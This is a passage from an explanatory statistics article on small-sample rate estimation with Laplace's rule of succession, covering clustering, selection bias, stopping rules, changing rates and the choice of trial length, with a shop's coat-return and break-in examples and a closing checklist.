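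A rough remedy is to scale down the counts before using any of the formulas. If all ten buyers in two groups of five returned the coat, Laplace's rule would give 11/12, or 92%. Scaling the counts down to 3.3 returns from 3.3 buyers reduces this to 81%, and the lower end of Wilson's 95% range falls from 72% to 46%. For larger surveys, *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* puts the design effect inside the square root of the usual margin of error, which is equivalent to scaling down the counts.

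The correlation is hard to estimate from a few clusters, so it usually has to come from earlier data or a pilot study. The shop also needs to record who came with whom. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* had 536 participants from 12 class sections but hadn't kept the section labels, so it could report only that the sample would be equivalent to 373 independent people if the correlation were 0.01 and 100 if it were 0.10.

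### Samples that came to notice

Selection usually exaggerates whatever made a record interesting. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) describes a study by Lohmueller and colleagues of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. For 24 of them, the first positive report gave a stronger link than the remaining studies did.

Whether shrinkage corrects this depends on how the selection happened. Suppose a shop tries each of 1,000 coats on three buyers and looks only at the coats that all three returned. If the true rates follow the prior with a central rate of 20% and a strength of 10, there will be about 18 such coats, with an average true rate of 38%. This matches the shop's estimate for its new coat, so the estimate needs no further correction. The general reason, which the statistician Dawid gave in 1994, is that a posterior already takes account of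 all the data, so it is the same whether somebody chose the coat in advance or because of its results.

Shrinkage usually adds bias, but *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that shrinkage is needed to reduce bias when people focus on interesting results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) confirms this with 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the statistically significant results, the unadjusted estimates were too high on average, but estimates shrunk with the correct prior were not.

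However, the prior has to be roughly right. Laplace's rule would estimate an 80% return rate for each of the 18 coats. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them small, and selected the 932 with the most striking measurements. The 95% intervals from a flat prior contained 95.1% of all the true values but only 65.4% of the selected ones. The 95% intervals from the prior that generated the effects contained 95.3% of the selected values.

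Even a correct prior can lead to a wrong estimate if someone chooses which samples of the same coat to report. Suppose a rival manufacturer tries the coat on one group of three buyers after another until a whole group returns it, then reports only that group. Every coat with a return rate above zero would eventually produce such a report. The three returns therefore give the shop no information about this coat, and its estimate should stay at 20% instead of rising to 38%. To learn anything from the report, the shop would need to know how many groups the manufacturer had tried.

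Missing cases cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop records every return but hears from only a quarter of the buyers who keep the coat. At a true return rate of 20%, the recorded share of returns averages

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.25}=50\%$$

With the same prior, 50 returns in 100 recorded cases give an estimate of 47%, and 500 in 1,000 give 49.7%. More data make the estimate worse here because the prior was right and the records increasingly outweigh it. The range also narrows around the wrong rate.

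The best remedy is to start from a complete list of sales and find out what happened to each coat. If that is impossible but the shop knows that it hears from a quarter of the satisfied buyers, it can count each one who answers as four when calculating the proportion. A weighted count gives less information than the same number of real cases, so the range should still reflect the number of buyers who answered.

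A complete list can also come from the wrong population. Zabell remarks that someone recording the colours of ravens in practice sees only the ones nearby. The first buyers of a coat may be regular customers who know how the shop's sizes fit. They could return coats less often than later buyers, and a complete record of their returns would not reveal the difference.

### Rates that change

Cases from before a change pull the estimate towards the old rate. Suppose 15 of 30 buyers returned a coat before the shop corrected the size label, and none of the three buyers since then have returned it. Laplace's rule gives a return rate of 46% if the shop combines the records and 20% if it uses only the new buyers.

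A slightly outdated sample of 30 can be more useful than a current sample of three, so throwing away the old records isn't always best. The table shows the typical error of the sample proportion, in percentage points, when the new rate is 20% and the shop has 30 old buyers and three new ones.

| Old return rate | Only the three new buyers | All 33 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 7 |
| 30% | 23 | 12 |
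| 50% | 23 | 29 |

The old records help as long as the old rate was below about 44%. The shop doesn't know either rate, so it has to judge how much the new label is likely to have changed the rate. It can compromise by counting each old buyer as a fraction of a new one. If an old buyer counts as a tenth, the 30 old buyers count as 3 buyers with 1.5 returns, and Laplace's rule gives 2.5/8, or 31%.

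The order of the results can reveal a change that nobody knew about. If five of ten buyers return the coat, exchangeability makes all 252 possible orders equally probable. The returns all come first or all come last in only two of those orders, so the chance of such a split is 0.8%. A shop that sees one should ask what changed halfway through. This check can't help when all three buyers have returned the coat, because a unanimous sample has only one possible order.

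### When the sampling stopped

Suppose the true return rate is 10%, and the shop counts buyers until the first return and then calculates its estimate. One time in ten, the very first buyer returns the coat and the sample proportion is 100%. If the first return comes from the nth buyer, the proportion is 1/n, and its average over repeated samples is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac1n\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}\approx 0.26$$

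The rule of succession gives 2/(n + 2), which averages about 27%. If the sample size had been fixed in advance at ten buyers, the sample proportion would average 10% and the rule of succession about 17%. Stopping at a success makes both estimates too high on average, because the last observation is always a success.

Statisticians call this *inverse binomial sampling* when the shop continues until a chosen number of successes, r. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) traces the method to J. B. S. Haldane in 1945. For r of at least two, an unbiased estimate is

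$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

If the second return comes from the tenth buyer, this gives 1/9, or 11%, instead of 20%. For r = 1, the only unbiased estimate is 100% if the first buyer returns the coat and 0% otherwise, so a shop whose seventh buyer made the first return would have to report a return rate of 0% despite having seen a return.

The stopping rule changes these averages but not the shape of the likelihood curve. If sampling stops at the first return, the probability that it comes from the nth buyer is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If the number of buyers is fixed at n in advance, the probability of exactly one return is n times as large for every p. The constant n doesn't affect relative likelihoods and cancels in Bayes' theorem. More generally, a stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by the probability of continuing after each earlier result and stopping after the last. If that probability depends only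 on the results, it is the same for every p.

Wolpert's *Statistical Inference* gives an example with seven successes and three failures. One experimenter planned ten trials, and another planned to stop at the third failure.

| | Ten trials planned | Until the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 120p⁷(1 − p)³ | 36p⁷(1 − p)³ |
| Chance of seven or more successes if p = 50% | 17.2% | 9.0% |
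| Posterior probability that p is at most 50%, flat prior | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| The same, with Jeffreys's prior | 10.2% | 7.0% |

A frequentist who rejects a rate of 50% when the chance in the second row is below 10% would reject it in the second experiment only. A Bayesian with a flat prior reaches the same conclusion in both, and the rule of succession gives 8/12, or 67%, for the next trial either way. Jeffreys's prior gives different answers because its formula averages over the samples that could have occurred, and the stopping rule determines which ones could. (Wolpert's notes print the two figures in the last row the other way round.)

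Frequentists hold that the stopping rule matters. Mayo argues in *Who is allowed to cheat* (Error Statistics, 2013) that it is more than the experimenter's private intention, because it changes how often the test goes wrong. For example, a manager who dislikes a supplier might count buyers until returns outnumber kept coats. If the true return rate is 20% and the manager is willing to count indefinitely, the chance of reaching that point is 25%. If the manager fixes the number of buyers at 11 in advance, the chance that most coats are returned is only about 1%. Fletcher argues in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (2023) that anyone who ignores stopping rules must accept that an experiment's tendency to support false conclusions doesn't affect the evidence it provides.

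A Bayesian can answer that the manager's record is weaker than it sounds. Most of these "majorities" consist of one return from one buyer, which gives an estimate of only 27% under the prior with a central rate of 20% and a strength of 10. The posterior also means the same thing whatever the stopping rule. Suppose many shops have return rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each stops at its first return. The average true rate is 2/3 among shops that stop after one buyer and 1/2 among those that stop after two, as the rule of succession gives. But the rule's estimates are too high on average for shops with a true rate of 10%, and too low for those with a true rate of 90%, where they average 65%. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) describes a similar result for the odds between two hypotheses, which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated by simulation.

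This defence holds only if the true rates follow the prior. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated Rouder's simulation, collecting data until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds were correct. With the effect fixed at one plausible value, the odds were slightly wrong for a fixed sample size and much too extreme with early stopping. They conclude that only someone whose prior properly represents their beliefs can ignore the stopping rule altogether.

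A shop with a well-founded prior can therefore ignore why it stopped counting, unless the reason carries extra information about the rate. If it stopped selling the coat after three buyers because the supplier warned of a fault, for example, the warning is also evidence about the rate. A shop that uses Laplace's rule as a convenient default should say how it decided when to stop, or choose the sample size in advance.

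### What counts as one trial

For events that can happen at any time, the number of trials depends on the length of time we choose to count as one trial. Suppose the shop has been open for a year without a break-in. If a year is one trial, the rule of succession gives a 1/3 chance of a break-in next year. If a month is one trial, there have been 12 trials without a break-in, and the formula for several further cases gives a 12/25 chance of at least one break-in during the next 12 months.

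| One trial | Chance of a break-in in the first year, before any data | Chance in the second year, after a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1/2 | 33% |
| A month | 12/13 | 48% |
| A day | 365/366 | 49.9% |

The first column shows where the disagreement comes from. A flat prior for the chance of a break-in each day makes a full year without one very unlikely, while a flat prior for the yearly chance makes it as likely as not. A year of data narrows the difference between the answers but doesn't remove it.

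Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, solve this by letting the trials become infinitely short. After S events in a period of length T, the chance of no events in a further period of length t is

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+1)}$$

To see where this comes from, suppose that events occur independently at a constant average rate λ. The chance of none in a period t is then e^(−λt), and the likelihood of S events in a period T is proportional to λ^S e^(−λT). With a flat prior for λ, averaging over the posterior gives

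$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\lambda^{S}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{S}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}=\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{S+1}$$

which is the same formula. Only the ratio of t to T matters, so years and days give the same answer. For the shop, the chance of a break-in is 50% in the next year and 1/13, or 7.7%, in the next month.

Someone who prefers the ordinary rule can get nearly the same result as the formula by using short trials. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Laws of Succession* estimates the chance of another event in the next week, given four in the past year. The estimate is 9.3% with weekly trials, 9.2% with daily ones and 9.1% with the formula.

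Sevilla and Erdil's main example is a forecast, made in July 2022, of whether Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030, about 7.5 years later. The last three had been in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Sevilla and Erdil started their record with the 2010 earthquake, so it covered about 12 years and was certain to include that earthquake. The 2010 earthquake therefore doesn't count as evidence about the rate, which leaves S = 2.

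The forecast still depends on whether we add an imaginary event, which is what the "+1" in the exponent does. Without the "+1", the formula corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/λ. Sevilla and Erdil derive this prior by requiring it to look the same in any unit of time. But the flat prior for λ also gives forecasts that don't depend on the unit, so this requirement can't settle the choice.

| Chilean earthquakes used | Length of record | Chance before 2030, no imaginary event | Chance with one imaginary event |
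|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest | 7 years | 0% | 52% |
| The latest 3 | 12 years | 62% | 77% |
| The latest 14 | 116.5 years | 56% | 58% |

Sevilla and Erdil recommend always adding the imaginary event, because without it the estimated probability of another event is zero when the record has no counted events. But they leave it out of the three-earthquake calculation and get 62%. The choice matters much less with the longer record, which is also a better basis for the forecast.

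The formula also works badly when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. After one year without a break-in, it gives a 91% chance of at least one in the next ten years, mostly because of the imaginary event. As with the coat, background knowledge is a better solution. If similar shops have about one break-in every ten years, the shop could add one imaginary event and ten imaginary years. The chance of a break-in next year is then

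$$1-\frac{11}{12}\approx 8\%$$

instead of 50%. Sevilla and Erdil agree that such a prior is better when the information is available, and present their formula as a rule of thumb for when it isn't.

### Checking someone else's estimate

The order below puts the problems that can make a sample useless before those that only change a calculation.

1. Find the original counts and what they count. "100% of buyers returned it" could mean three people or 3,000.
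2. Ask how the record came to your attention and which cases are missing from it. If you can't find out how many cases or samples went unreported, give the result very little weight.
3. Compare the cases with the ones you want to predict. Discount those from before an important change or from a different kind of customer.
4. Count the independent groups. If the cases came in clusters, reduce the counts to the effective sample size.
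5. Ask why the sampling stopped when it did and, for events over time, what counted as one trial.
6. Look for the prior behind the estimate, including the flat prior behind Laplace's rule, and recalculate with a central rate from comparable cases.
7. Work out a range from the corrected counts, and see whether your decision would be the same at both ends.
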